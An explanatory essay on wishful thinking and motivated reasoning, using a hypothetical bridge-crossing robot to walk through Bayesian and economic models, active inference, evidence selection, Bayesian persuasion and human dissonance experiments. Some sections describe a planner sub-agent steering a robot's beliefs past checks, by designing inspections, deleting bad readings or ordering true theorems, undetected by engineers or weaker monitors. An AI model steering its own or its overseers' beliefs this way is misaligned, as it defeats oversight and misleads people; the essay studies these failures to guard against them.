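In another version of the model, the agent distorts its reading of new evidence instead of its final belief. If the robot persuaded itself that rust was equally common on sound and unsound bridges, seeing rusty cables would leave its credence at 0.75 instead of lowering it to 0.6. Its updating would still follow Bayes' theorem, so protecting the updating rule is not enough to prevent wishful thinking if the robot's goals can influence the probabilities it uses.

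The exponential formula depends on this particular cost. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) replaces that cost with a broader family of divergences, and *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) uses a threshold cost.

### When the only cost is a bad decision

Caplin and Leahy's robot doesn't consider the harm a false belief could cause. At a θ of 10 it crosses the bridge, and the 40 per cent chance of a fall matters only because it makes optimism harder to sustain. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) takes the opposite approach. Distorting a belief carries no direct penalty, but the agent acts on the belief and bears the consequences.

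They define optimal beliefs as those that maximise the agent's average well-being over its life. In a simple two-period case, the agent first looks forward to an outcome, which feels better or worse depending on its beliefs, and then has an experience that depends on the true probabilities.

If the robot believed that the bridge was certain to hold, it would look forward to 10 and then cross, but crossing is really worth −14, so its average over the two periods would be −2. Taking the road gives it 4 in both periods, so the optimal belief is one that keeps it off the bridge. The waterproof robot loses only 4 in a fall, so it crosses even with accurate beliefs and expects 4.4. Believing that the bridge is perfectly safe doesn't change what it does, and raises its average from 4.4 to 7.2.

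The original robot would start deceiving itself if the bridge were slightly more likely to hold. With a true probability of 0.85, crossing is worth 1, so the road is still the right choice. But if the robot were certain that the bridge would hold, its average well-being would be (10 + 1) / 2, or 5.5, and it would cross.

Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism usually does more good than harm when an agent can adjust its action by degrees, as an investor can. A slightly wrong investment is almost as good as the best one, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. If a small bias adds 0.1 to the pleasure of anticipation and takes 0.01 off the results, then a bias a tenth as large might add 0.01 and take off only 0.0001. An agent with accurate beliefs can therefore become slightly more optimistic with almost no loss in results. The investors in their model overestimate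 the return on what they hold, and may buy assets that resemble lottery tickets even when these lose money on average.

In this model, something has to know the true probabilities to choose the false ones. Caplin and Leahy object that the agent is in effect two selves, one that weighs beliefs objectively and one that acts on the result. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that their model resembles a divided self. They treat the choice of beliefs as a hard-wired, unconscious process, and the agent never finds out that it is biased. An artificial agent built this way would keep an accurate world model and hide it from the part that makes decisions.

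### Reversing the sign

Engineers and economists also distort beliefs deliberately, for the sake of caution. In robust control, a decision-maker who fears that its model is wrong plans for the worst beliefs that remain plausible. Caplin and Leahy took their cost function from work on this subject by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Hansen and Sargent's agent picks q to make its expected utility as low as possible and pays the same kind of cost for moving away from p, which changes the sign of the exponent:

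q(s) = p(s) × exp( −u(a, s) / θ ) / Z

At a θ of 20, a robot considering the bridge would now plan with a credence of 0.07 instead of 0.6, and crossing would look worth −33. The different rules lead the robot to start crossing at very different levels of evidence:

| Planning rule | Robot prefers to cross if the evidence gives more than |
|---|---|
| Assume success, world model not frozen | 0.0025 |
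| Wishful thinking, θ = 10 | 0.55 |
| Wishful thinking, θ = 20 | 0.73 |
| Optimal expectations | 0.8 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.9 |
| Robust control, θ = 20 | 0.98 |

Caution can also lead to a worse choice. If the evidence puts the bridge's chance of holding at 0.95, crossing is worth 7, but the robust robot takes the road, which is worth 3 less. That may be sensible when the model is doubtful and a fall would do great harm. But the 0.07 is a planning device, and a robot that reported it as its real opinion of the bridge would mislead people. In a 2016 draft of *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy leave open when people lean towards caution and when they lean towards hope.

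### A thermostat that expects its set point

If planning and wishful thinking have the same mathematics, human wishful thinking may come from planning. Several readers of John Wentworth's essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggested this, although Wentworth's own explanation is that a short-sighted planner in the brain tricks a longer-sighted one.

One commenter tentatively proposed that the brain plans by something like Levine's inference but doesn't reliably label what it controls. Wentworth's example is playing a computer game at 10 pm, when it is time for bed. One part of the brain predicts that the player will keep playing, and another requires that he not be tired tomorrow. Both can be right only if staying up doesn't make him tired. So the brain lowers the probability that he will be tired after a late night, which it should have kept fixed.

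Another commenter pointed to diffusion planners, which start from random noise and refine a whole trajectory at once. Such a planner can fill in the states of the world along with the actions, so nothing in its design separates choosing what to do from imagining a convenient world. The commenter said these planners perform well anyway. Levine's analysis suggests that filling in the states does no harm when each action has only one possible result.

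In the longest argument, a commenter who designs control systems for a living claimed that a good temperature controller always expects the temperature to be at its set point. If it expected a lower temperature, it would add heat, and if it expected a higher one, it would cut the heat, until the expectation matched the target. On this view, any mind that tries to change the world has to expect what it wants, which is why coaches tell players they must believe they can win.

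One reply is that an agent can't choose between actions unless it predicts different outcomes for them. Suppose a controller is heating a bath from 36 degrees to a set point of 38, and each unit of heat warms the water by half a degree. The controller predicts 36 degrees if it adds nothing, 37 if it adds two units, 38 if it adds four and 39 if it adds six. It picks four units, and it then does expect 38. But if it had predicted 38 degrees for every amount of heat, it would have had no reason to prefer one amount to another.

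The engineer answered that real controllers don't compare options like this, but make one prediction and correct it, many times a second. That is true of many controllers, but their designers have already worked out how the temperature responds to heat and built the answer into the rule the controller follows.

The two sides also disagreed about the case of a heater that can supply only two units, too few to reach 38 degrees. A controller without information about this limit will keep wrongly predicting 38, which the engineer compared to a person beating his head against a wall. The critic called this ignorance. It would be motivated reasoning only if the controller had that information and disregarded it because its goal was 38. An observer can't tell which is happening from the heater's output alone.

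The critic's argument is stronger. The controller predicts that it will reach its set point because it has found an action that will get it there. When no such action exists, an accurate controller predicts that it will miss. An agent can also try for something it may well not get, as the waterproof robot does when it sets out across the bridge despite estimating a 40 per cent chance of falling. The coach's advice makes sense where confidence improves performance, as it did for the robot on the narrow bridge, but trying doesn't generally require certainty.

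### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends the thermostat argument to whole minds. It holds that brains work to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. A brain can change its prediction, through perception or learning, or it can act to make the world fit the prediction. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles move until the sensations match. Likewise, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it won't be hungry.

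If this is right, beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing, and a strict barrier between them makes little sense. But *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critique of the theory's central principle, argues that even a simple thermostat is easier to understand without it. A metal coil moves as the temperature changes and switches on a heater. This explanation is more direct than describing the process as a prediction that the heater makes come true.

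The theory also leaves open which mismatches a planning agent should remove by acting and which by learning. Suppose the robot predicts an early delivery and then sees rust. It could remove the mismatch by giving up on the early delivery or by discounting the rust. Active inference handles this with a weight called precision, which determines how far a prediction or a piece of evidence can move the other. A goal is a prediction with a high weight, so evidence changes it little and it drives action instead.

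Poorly chosen weights would produce wishful thinking. Suppose the bath controller blends its goal of 38 degrees with a thermometer reading of 36, giving the goal nine times the weight of the reading. Its estimate is 37.8 degrees, so it adds 0.4 units of heat instead of 4, and the water warms to only 36.2. To avoid this, the controller has to keep its goal out of its estimate of the current temperature while still using the goal to guide the heater. Freezing the world model in Levine's planner creates much the same separation.

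Demski sees active inference as an attempt to close the gradient gap with one learning process instead of two, but he suspects that it obscures the problem more than it solves it. He thinks the theory is too simple in its basic form and also has too many adjustable parts. Its simplicity counts for much less when its defenders have to add goals back in to make it fit real behaviour.

Demski also doubts that active inference can account for curiosity. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would seek out the familiar, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box. Demski thinks people seem closer to the knowledge-seeking agent, and designers of reinforcement learners often add a reward for novelty because it helps the learners learn. Some versions of active inference do assign value to gaining information, and Demski grants that not every version predicts a preference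 for the familiar.

He suggested testing this on animals that don't live in groups, since a social animal might have other reasons for wanting its predictions to come true. Suppose false feedback misleads an animal about the position of an object it is pushing towards a target. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal driven by its predictions might first push the object to where the animal had thought it was, while one driven by the reward would push it straight to the target. Even that detour might not show that predictions drive the animal, because it could be going back to pick up a route it had already learned.

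## Biasing beliefs by choosing evidence, attention and when to stop

Freezing the world model during planning stops a robot from assuming that a rusty bridge will hold. But the robot still points its camera according to its goals, and its world model learns from whatever the camera records. The planner can therefore bias the robot's beliefs without changing the learning rule, by choosing the data it learns from.

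### Choosing the data

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes notes that people resist the crudest wishful thinking quite well. Nobody spends all day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full of cash. On his account, the brain's world model learns by predictive learning, so one look inside the wallet teaches the owner that it is empty, whatever she wants to be true. Her desires still affect where she looks, what she reads and whom she talks to.

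Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't believe it just by deciding to, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model will learn from those stories, and he will come to hold the belief strongly and sincerely.

All 50 stories might be true. The trick depends on keeping his attention off the search. If he remembered how he had found the stories, he would realise that such a search could turn up 50 about almost any large group.

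This need not be deliberate. Doubting a belief can be unpleasant, for example because it can mean losing the respect of friends or having to rethink everything connected with the belief. People learn from experience that taking a good opposing argument seriously often ends in doubt. Anyone who can plan a few steps ahead will then find such an argument unappealing before reading it. Byrnes thinks this can happen even to someone who sincerely wants to be more open-minded.

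### Why people give up looking for flaws

Attention also selects among thoughts. Byrnes uses "valence" to mean a brain signal that marks a thought as good or bad. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and discard those with negative valence. The valence of a complex thought is roughly the sum of its parts' valences.

Someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how keeps the ending in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and searches for beginnings that would plausibly lead to it. She likes the ending, so it adds positive valence to every thought along the way and keeps her searching. An engineer who asks how a new widget might fail has to search in the same way, but the ending is "and then the widget will fail", which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. This makes every thought in the search a little unpleasant, so the engineer tends not to start,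 or stops at the slightest excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations set up "red teams", whose members have the job of wanting the plan to fail.

A thinker can give up early without distorting its beliefs, as long as it remembers that it gave up early. Suppose an hour's thought would reveal the weakness in 90 per cent of the bridges that will fail, a minute's thought would reveal it in 5 per cent, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the robot thinks for an hour and finds nothing, its credence that the bridge will hold should rise from 0.6 to 0.94. If it finds nothing after a minute, its credence should rise only to 0.61. A robot that quits after a minute, and records only that it looked for weaknesses and found none, may raise its credence to 0.94 and cross.

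Byrnes gives one exception to his model. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may think of one disaster after another, even though each thought is horrible and the parent wants the child to be safe. He attributes this to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like a bad itch, forces thoughts onto its subject, so when the brain discards one frightening thought, it can only find another.

Byrnes's remedies work by raising the total. If the idea of the widget failing contributes −3 and pride in being a careful engineer contributes 2, the total is −1 and the engineer stops searching. The search continues if failure becomes less shameful, say −1, or if pride in checking rises to 4. Everyday life teaches some of these habits. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet when they are wrong, whereas a mistaken political belief seldom harms the believer directly.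 Byrnes offers the model as one way motivated reasoning could work, and he suspects that any capable thinker would be somewhat susceptible to it.

### What an informed reasoner cannot do to itself

Byrnes's reader had to avoid thinking about his own search. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that biasing an inquiry always requires something like this, because nobody can do it knowingly. He imagines wanting evidence that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. A loyal friend who knows the truth could agree to tell him if he is popular and to say nothing if he isn't. But then he could infer from the friend's silence that he isn't popular.

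The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies with the example of a reader choosing between a creationist book and a biology textbook. If she picks the creationist book, she expects it to contain facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, so her present view should already allow for them. If those facts turn out to be weaker than she expected, she should become more confident in evolution. Similarly, a juror who has just heard a fairly strong prosecution case knew all along that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts, and so should wait to see how strong the defence is.

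Skyrms's condition for trusting a change of belief implied that an agent's possible later credences average out to its present one. For a Bayesian who knows how its evidence is chosen, the same equality has a short proof. Suppose that a plan for gathering evidence will produce exactly one of the results E_1, E_2 and so on, and that the agent knows how likely the plan is to produce each result if a hypothesis H is true and if it is false. After result E_k, its credence in H will be P(H | E_k). The average of these later credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is

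Σ P(E_k) × P(H | E_k) = Σ P(H and E_k) = P(H)

The last step works because the results cover every possibility without overlapping. The equality holds whichever plan the agent picks. A plan can make credence likely to rise, but only if the rise is small or the possible fall is large.

### Looking until the answer comes out right

The robot only needs a credence of 0.9 to cross, not a rise in its average credence, so it might keep inspecting the bridge until it reaches that threshold and then stop. Statisticians have long worried about investigators who collect data until the results favour the conclusion they wanted.

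Suppose there are 1,000 bridges that look just like this one, and 600 of them will hold. If the robot's credences are accurate, 90 per cent of the bridges at which it stops gathering evidence with a credence of 0.9 will hold. Since only 600 bridges will hold, it can stop at that credence for at most 600 / 0.9, or about 667, of them. So the robot can get itself to cross at most two times in three. About 67 of those 667 bridges will fail, which is a sixth of the 400 unsound bridges. So if the bridge is unsound, the robot has at most a one in six chance of reaching 0.9.

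To get the general rule, let p be the agent's present credence, x the credence it wants to reach, and r its chance of ever reaching x. The agent stops when it reaches x or runs out of tests, and its average credence at that point must be p. The cases where it succeeded contribute at least r × x to this average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So r × x is at most p, and

r ≤ p / x

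The rule holds for any number of tests and any way of choosing the next one, provided that the agent knows how it is choosing. It also assumes that the agent's prior probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians sometimes use "improper" priors, which don't, and the rule can fail with these.

A robot that takes repeated readings comes close to the limit. Suppose each reading is good with probability 2/3 if the bridge is sound and 1/3 if it isn't. A good reading then doubles the odds that the bridge will hold, and a bad one halves them. The odds start at 3 to 2 and must reach 9 to 1, so the robot needs three more good readings than bad ones, which takes the odds to 12 to 1.

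On a sound bridge, this will happen sooner or later. On an unsound one, let h be the chance that good readings ever get one ahead. Either the next reading is good, or it is bad and the robot has to gain two, so

h = 1/3 + 2/3 × h²

The solution that applies here is 1/2, so the chance of ever getting three ahead is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The robot therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.65, which equals 0.6 divided by 12/13, the credence it stops at.

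One in 13 of the bridges that pass will fail, just as a credence of 12/13 implies, so the robot's answer isn't overconfident even though the robot stopped because it liked that answer. Salow makes the same point about someone who wants to believe that a coin favours heads and already knows that it doesn't favour tails. She can toss it until heads outnumber tails, which is bound to happen eventually. But if it takes 99 tosses to get 50 heads and 49 tails, the result is better evidence that the coin is fair than that it favours heads.

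### Persuasion within the limit

A rule about averages leaves plenty of room for influence when a decision depends on a threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but has to report the full outcome.

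Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Sixty percent is the highest conviction rate that the rule above allows, since 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

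The same thing can happen between two parts of one agent. Suppose one part of the robot chooses the inspections and earns a reward whenever the robot crosses a bridge. Another part chooses the route, using a protected credence and the usual payoffs of 10, −50 and 4. The first part earns the most reward by choosing a test that passes every sound bridge and one in six unsound bridges.

| Inspection | Robot crosses | Robot falls in | Robot's expected utility |
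|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | never | 4 |
| Inspector's favourite | 67% of the time | 7% of the time | 4 |
| Perfect | 60% of the time | never | 7.6 |

By Good's theorem, the robot can't expect to do worse with a free test than with none. But the inspector has eliminated the entire gain of 3.6 that the robot would have expected from a perfect inspection. Engineers who checked the robot's beliefs would find nothing wrong with them, because 90 per cent of the bridges to which it gave a credence of 0.9 would hold.

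Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who wants the same action whatever the truth is can gain from this kind of influence if the receiver isn't already taking that action and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't alter what she does. Good news can then lead her to take the action, while bad news leaves the sender no worse off because she was going to refuse anyway. An inspector whose reward rose in proportion to the robot's credence would have nothing to gain from designing tests, since the average credence would stay at 0.6.

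Their model assumes that the receiver sees how the test works and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. They prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver gives the sender a larger gain, even one that allows distortion or concealment. Being able to withhold results makes no difference if the receiver knows which test the sender ran and the sender can't fake a result, because a rational receiver treats silence as a sign of bad news.

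So protecting the robot's beliefs doesn't protect its decisions from a part with other goals. Letting the part that would be harmed by a fall choose the inspections would help, because it would pick the perfect test if that test used no resources.

### Where the limit fails

All these limits apply to a reasoner that knows how its evidence was selected. The robot might inspect only the sounder end of the bridge. That end might look good on 95 per cent of sound bridges and 80 per cent of unsound ones, which usually fail at the other end. If the robot's model leaves out the choice of end, it might treat the report as the result of an ordinary test that passes 90 per cent of sound bridges and 10 per cent of unsound ones.

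| Report on the sounder end | How often | Credence if the robot allows for the choice | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 89% | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Bad | 11% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The informed robot takes the road regardless of the report. The other robot reaches a credence of 0.93 in 89 per cent of cases, although the rule would allow this in only 64 per cent. It crosses each time and averages about −10 per delivery.

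Forgetting can do even more damage. Suppose the robot that takes repeated readings deletes the bad ones and keeps no record of the deletions. Three good readings then take it past 0.9, and on an unsound bridge it will collect them after nine readings on average. Its chance of persuading itself to cross an unsound bridge rises from one in eight to certainty. In Salow's human version, someone asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, then forgets having asked. Salow adds that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. Selective reading may therefore work quite well on them, even though it wouldn't work on someone who thought it through.

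A more disputed exception concerns reasoners who can't tell what evidence they have. Salow imagines asking a friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall in good conditions is conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who sees the white wall under red light learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that they lack the conclusive evidence. If they are right, looking at the wall might prove to Salow that he is popular but could never give him evidence that he isn't. He finds this absurd, and concludes that we must always be able to tell from our evidence what our evidence is. He argues that, within a Bayesian framework, this principle is true if and only if people can't bias their own inquiries.

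A reasoner may know exactly what it observed and still not know how to interpret it. An essay in Phenomenal World describes a friend who flips a fair coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The grin might be a hint, a trick, or a trick on someone who expects a trick. According to the essay, even rational people find it hard to know how to react to ambiguous evidence like this. A robot with an unfamiliar sensor could have the same difficulty, and then nobody could say exactly which credence the rule about averages applies to.

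### True theorems in a misleading order

The proof about averages also assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real agent does. This matters most for thinking, where the agent makes no new observations and only works out more of the consequences of the evidence it already has. Salow deliberately leaves open whether someone could bias this kind of inquiry.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how far such steering can go. It considers a reasoner that has a computable probability distribution and updates it each time someone shows it a proof. A teacher who presents only valid proofs, but chooses their order, can push the reasoner's credence in a wide variety of sentences up or down as far as the teacher likes and keep it from ever settling.

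An example shows how a true theorem can mislead. Let X be the claim that a full stress calculation, which the robot hasn't finished, will show that the cables are strong enough. The robot gives X a credence of 0.6. The planner finds a proof of an unrelated arithmetic statement, Y, to which the robot gives a credence of 0.5. Seeing that proof would not change the robot's credence in X. Instead, the planner shows the robot only that "X or Y" is a theorem, which follows from Y. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the robot's credence in X rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Two more theorems of the same kind raise it to 0.86 and then 0.92, and the robot crosses.

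Finishing the calculation would stop this. But some mathematical sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so no calculation will ever settle them.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* constructs a prior that resists such steering. The prior gives each sentence a weight that limits how far proofs can push that sentence's probability, but the weights have to add up to 1. A commenter on the companion piece, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, points out that fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a weight above 0.01, so a teacher could still move the probabilities of the rest between about 0.01 and 0.99. A designer can use this prior to protect a short list of important claims, but not everything the agent might need to think about.

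### Letting the world model watch the planner

Most of these failures happen because the epistemic system has no information about how the planner picked the evidence. Demski's suggestion of giving it access to the planner's intentions addresses this, and it helps with more than one-sided inspections. If the robot's world model accounts for the planner deleting bad readings, it will give little weight to three good ones. If it accounts for the planner announcing "X or Y" whenever the planner has a proof of Y, it won't treat the announcement as evidence about X.

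For this to work, the world model needs a record of the planner's final choice, the searches the planner began and abandoned, how long each search lasted, and what the planner would have done if the results had been different. People have nothing close to a complete record like this, which may be why Byrnes's 50 stories are so effective.

Demski claimed that, in theory, a planner could not reliably fool a logical inductor in this way. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false, and simulates a market in which simple programs trade these contracts. By definition, no trading program that runs in reasonable time can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount.

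Suppose the planner has a trick that raises the price of "this bridge will hold" to 0.9 for a group of bridges of which only 60 per cent hold. A trading program that detects the trick can sell the contract for 0.9 and pay out 0.6 on average, earning 0.3 per bridge. As the program gets richer, its sales push the price further down towards 0.6. Any trick the planner uses repeatedly will eventually stop working, provided that some trading program can detect it, which is why it matters that the planner's intentions are visible.

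Demski's claim depends heavily on the word "reliably". The guarantee is about the long run, so the planner can still succeed any finite number of times. A robot might not survive the first. The traders also have to find out who was right. If the planner makes the robot too confident, the robot will cross bridges and the contracts will pay out. But a robot made too pessimistic will keep taking the road and may never learn that the bridges were sound.

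Transparency also gets harder as the planner gets more capable. A trading program can't profit from a trick it can't detect, and a planner with much more computing power than the traders may find tricks that none of them can detect. Even perfect transparency only restores the limits that hold for an informed reasoner, such as the judge, who knew everything about the prosecutor's methods and still convicted 30 innocent people for every 100 defendants.

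## What the evidence on human motivated reasoning shows

People don't keep a full record of how they chose their evidence and directed their thoughts, so we should expect their goals to bias their beliefs. Psychologists have been trying to measure this bias since the 1950s. Some recent experiments have found fairly clear evidence of it, but the best-known line of work has had problems.

### Paying people to lie

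In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested dissonance theory's surprising prediction that the more you pay people to say something they don't believe, the less they will come to believe it.

In cognitive dissonance theory, the amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C). D stands for the thoughts that clash with what the person said, and C for the thoughts that fit with it, such as a good reason for having said it. If D is 4 and C starts at 0, a small payment that adds 1 to C makes the ratio 0.8. A large payment that adds 12 makes it 0.25, so the person has much less pressure to change their mind.

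The experiment used 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next student, who was really working for the experimenter, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

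The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group. As the theory predicted, the students in the $1 group, who had the weakest excuse for lying, liked the tasks most.

The groups were small, though. Festinger and Carlsmith analysed 20 students in each, after dropping 7 of the 27 in the $1 group and 4 of the 24 in the $20 group. Five of the 11 dropped students had become suspicious. The other six had resisted, for instance by refusing the money or telling the next student the truth. Leaving these six out may have exaggerated the effect, because they were probably the least likely to convince themselves that they enjoyed the pegs, and four of them were in the $1 group.

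### A test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They told some people they were free to refuse and instructed others to go ahead. Someone who had no choice has an excuse, so she should feel less dissonance and change her mind less.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this version in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect with only 10 people in each group. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis covered 3,822 of them.

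Two groups wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, which in most places was a rise in their own tuition fees. One group was told that taking part was completely voluntary, and the other was simply told to write. A third group was also free to refuse, and wrote about other topics.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
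| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The students noticed how much choice they had, but the amount of choice made no difference to their opinions. Its effect was −0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores), and the data make a true effect above 0.04 unlikely. Two reviews of earlier experiments had estimated the effect at 0.51 and 0.81.

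Arguing for the policy did raise support, by 0.26 standard deviations compared with writing about something else, and it also made students feel more conflicted and uncomfortable. This fits Festinger's original theory, which was mainly about inconsistency rather than choice. But among the students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable supported it least. This could still fit the theory if changing one's mind relieves the discomfort, and Vaidis and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to test the role of feelings. Still, they found no sign that discomfort caused the change in support.

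Festinger and Carlsmith already knew of a simpler explanation from experiments in the mid-1950s. Someone who spends five minutes listing reasons for a fee rise may find that some of them are good. She has considered only one side, but the experimenter chose that side, so her own wishes needn't have played any part.

### What is left of dissonance theory

Critics of the replication pointed out that even the students who were told what to do felt fairly free to refuse, so they may also have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team that participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer in the same condition, and that researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory. The team agrees that it hasn't disproved dissonance theory, since it tested only one method of producing dissonance.

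The earlier experiments are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected about a hundred that used the same kind of essay task. Half had fewer than 14 people per group, and none had more than 70. A simple comparison needs about 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so they could have tried several and reported only the one that showed an effect. If many experiments with null results also went unpublished, the effect could be very small despite a hundred successful experiments.

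Some of the remaining evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, brings together studies of military conscription and fraternity initiations, and new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*, the classic book about a group that expected the world to end.

People seem to shift slightly towards a position they have argued for, and arguing against their own opinion makes them uncomfortable. But the large replication gives no good reason to think the discomfort causes the shift, so it is weak evidence that goals influence beliefs.

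### Failing to see a threat

Kunda (1990) argued that people need a reasonable-looking justification for the conclusions they want. This could be true even if dissonance theory is false. If she is right, people's wishes should affect their conclusions most when the evidence is ambiguous, because ambiguous evidence is easier to interpret favourably.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that bear on this prediction. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, a tilt in one of the two directions meant a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within about eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn money, so people had good reason to report what they saw.

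Participants were right 72.3 per cent of the time when the patch tilted in the safe direction, but only 68.6 per cent when it tilted in the dangerous direction. The next three experiments ran online and replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Experiment | Threat | Task | Loss of accuracy when the true answer was the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 points |
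| 2 | Losing money | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 points |
| 3 | Losing money | Overall tilt of eight patches | 4.3 points |
| 4 | Losing money | More common colour among 100 dots | 8.5 points |

Across these four experiments, participants averaged 78.1 per cent accuracy for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones, a difference of 8.3 points. The difference was larger when the pattern was harder to make out, as Kunda's thesis predicts. In the first experiment, it was about 2 points for the easiest patches and 8 for the hardest.

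Paying people more for correct answers did little to reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer up to 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10. In the first three experiments, people offered a larger bonus took longer to answer but were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The larger bonus then improved accuracy slightly, and it reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. Money seems to have helped only when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence.

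Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 didn't significantly increase people's bias either, though it made them more anxious. This is a problem for economic models in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its drawbacks, including the one Engelmann and colleagues started with. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that self-deception has no drawbacks up to a limit, which depends on how clear the evidence is, and is impossible beyond it.

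The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The group facing losses was 14 points less accurate when the pattern was bad. The group facing gains showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction, towards thinking they had missed a gain. Engelmann and colleagues think this may have been a form of insurance, because someone who correctly guessed that she had gained nothing could still win the accuracy bonus.

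These experiments are good evidence that fear can bias people's judgements, but they don't show that hope does the same. The size of the effect also varied so much between tasks that 8 points is a poor guide to how people judge a lump or a failing business.

### When an unbiased reasoner looks motivated

Engelmann and colleagues could change which pattern people wanted to see from one set of trials to the next. Most studies of motivated reasoning lack this control. A typical study gives the same report to supporters and opponents of a policy, and finds that each side trusts the report only if it agrees with them. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but so would different starting beliefs alone.

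Suppose two robots with different records arrive at the bridge. The first has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge will hold, and the second a credence of 0.1. Both receive a message saying the bridge will fail. Each thinks the sender is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time.

The first robot calculates that an expert would predict failure with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a guesser with probability 0.5. Its credence that the sender is an expert falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or 0.26. The second robot calculates that an expert would predict failure with probability 0.82, so its credence rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 0.62. The robots now disagree about the sender as well as the bridge, although neither used its goals in the calculation.

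Economists call this an identification problem, because two different causes would produce the same data. In his experiments on trust in news, the economist Michael Thaler tries to solve it by asking questions on which prior beliefs can't favour either answer. People first guess a politically charged number, such as a crime rate, choosing a guess they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They are then told that the true number is higher than their guess, or that it is lower. This message comes from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always lies, and they estimate the probability that it came from the truthful one.

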